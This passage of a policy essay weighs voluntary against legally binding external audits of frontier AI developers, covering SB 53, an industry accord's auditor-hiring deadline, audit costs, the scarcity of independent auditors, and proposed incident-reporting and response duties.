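| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls; try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is keeping its promises |

The promise to hire an auditor goes further than SB 53, but it sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could sign a contract on 31 December for a narrow audit that takes two years and still meet the hiring deadline. The accord will be much more useful if the companies disclose the auditors' scope, access and right to publish.

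### Binding duties or voluntary ones

The argument for voluntary arrangements is strongest while people are still working out how to audit these models. There are no generally accepted criteria, and a law that fixed a list of tests now could leave companies passing outdated benchmarks for years. Voluntary arrangements can also move fast. The White House accord led to promises with dates about nine weeks after it was signed. METR has also seen more inside Anthropic than any of these laws would have required. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with developers.

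Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises when they become inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points, KQED reports. Some agreements let a company back out of publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that, under such a clause, a bad finding may be published only as a statement that a review took place. Voluntary disclosure also tends to put candid companies at a disadvantage, since a company that describes its accidents attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet.

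Some evidence suggests that legal deadlines change what companies do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits. SB 53 may even encourage vague frameworks, because a company is less likely to break its commitments if it makes fewer of them.

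Cost is a weak objection to audits for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a limited audit of one system costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a broader one $1 million or more. For a company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of annual revenue. That is about the same as the law's maximum fine for one violation, so the fine alone is unlikely to persuade a company to pay for better checks.

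A limited audit usually takes several weeks, and OpenAI updated GPT-4o five times in less than a year. Requiring a full audit before every update would either delay useful fixes or push auditors to do superficial checks. Short tests at each update and a full audit once or twice a year would be more realistic. Small vendors need still lighter requirements, because even the cheapest of these audits could cost more than a clinic pays for its summariser.

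The shortage of auditors limits how fast any rule can take effect. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 reports that developers published with new models, and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some of these were partly funded by developers. If a law required deep audits of every model next year, many of the audits would probably be poor. The voluntary accord has the same problem, since it gave six companies four weeks to hire auditors from this small pool.

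The first duties to become binding should be those that need few auditors. Companies should have to report serious unexpected behaviour even if nobody was hurt, warn customers before changing a model, and publish the conditions on which their safety claims depend. Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to reduce the burden of reporting, such as a brief initial notice with details to follow, and periodic reports that combine less urgent incidents. They would also let regulators adjust the definitions as they learn more, which would reduce the risk that the requirements become a fixed checklist.

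Developers should also have to answer every serious outside finding within a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, by stating what they changed or why they changed nothing. If the details would help attackers, the developer could send its answer to a regulator instead of publishing it. The answers would cost little compared with an audit, and customers could tell whether the developer had quietly fixed a fault or ignored it.
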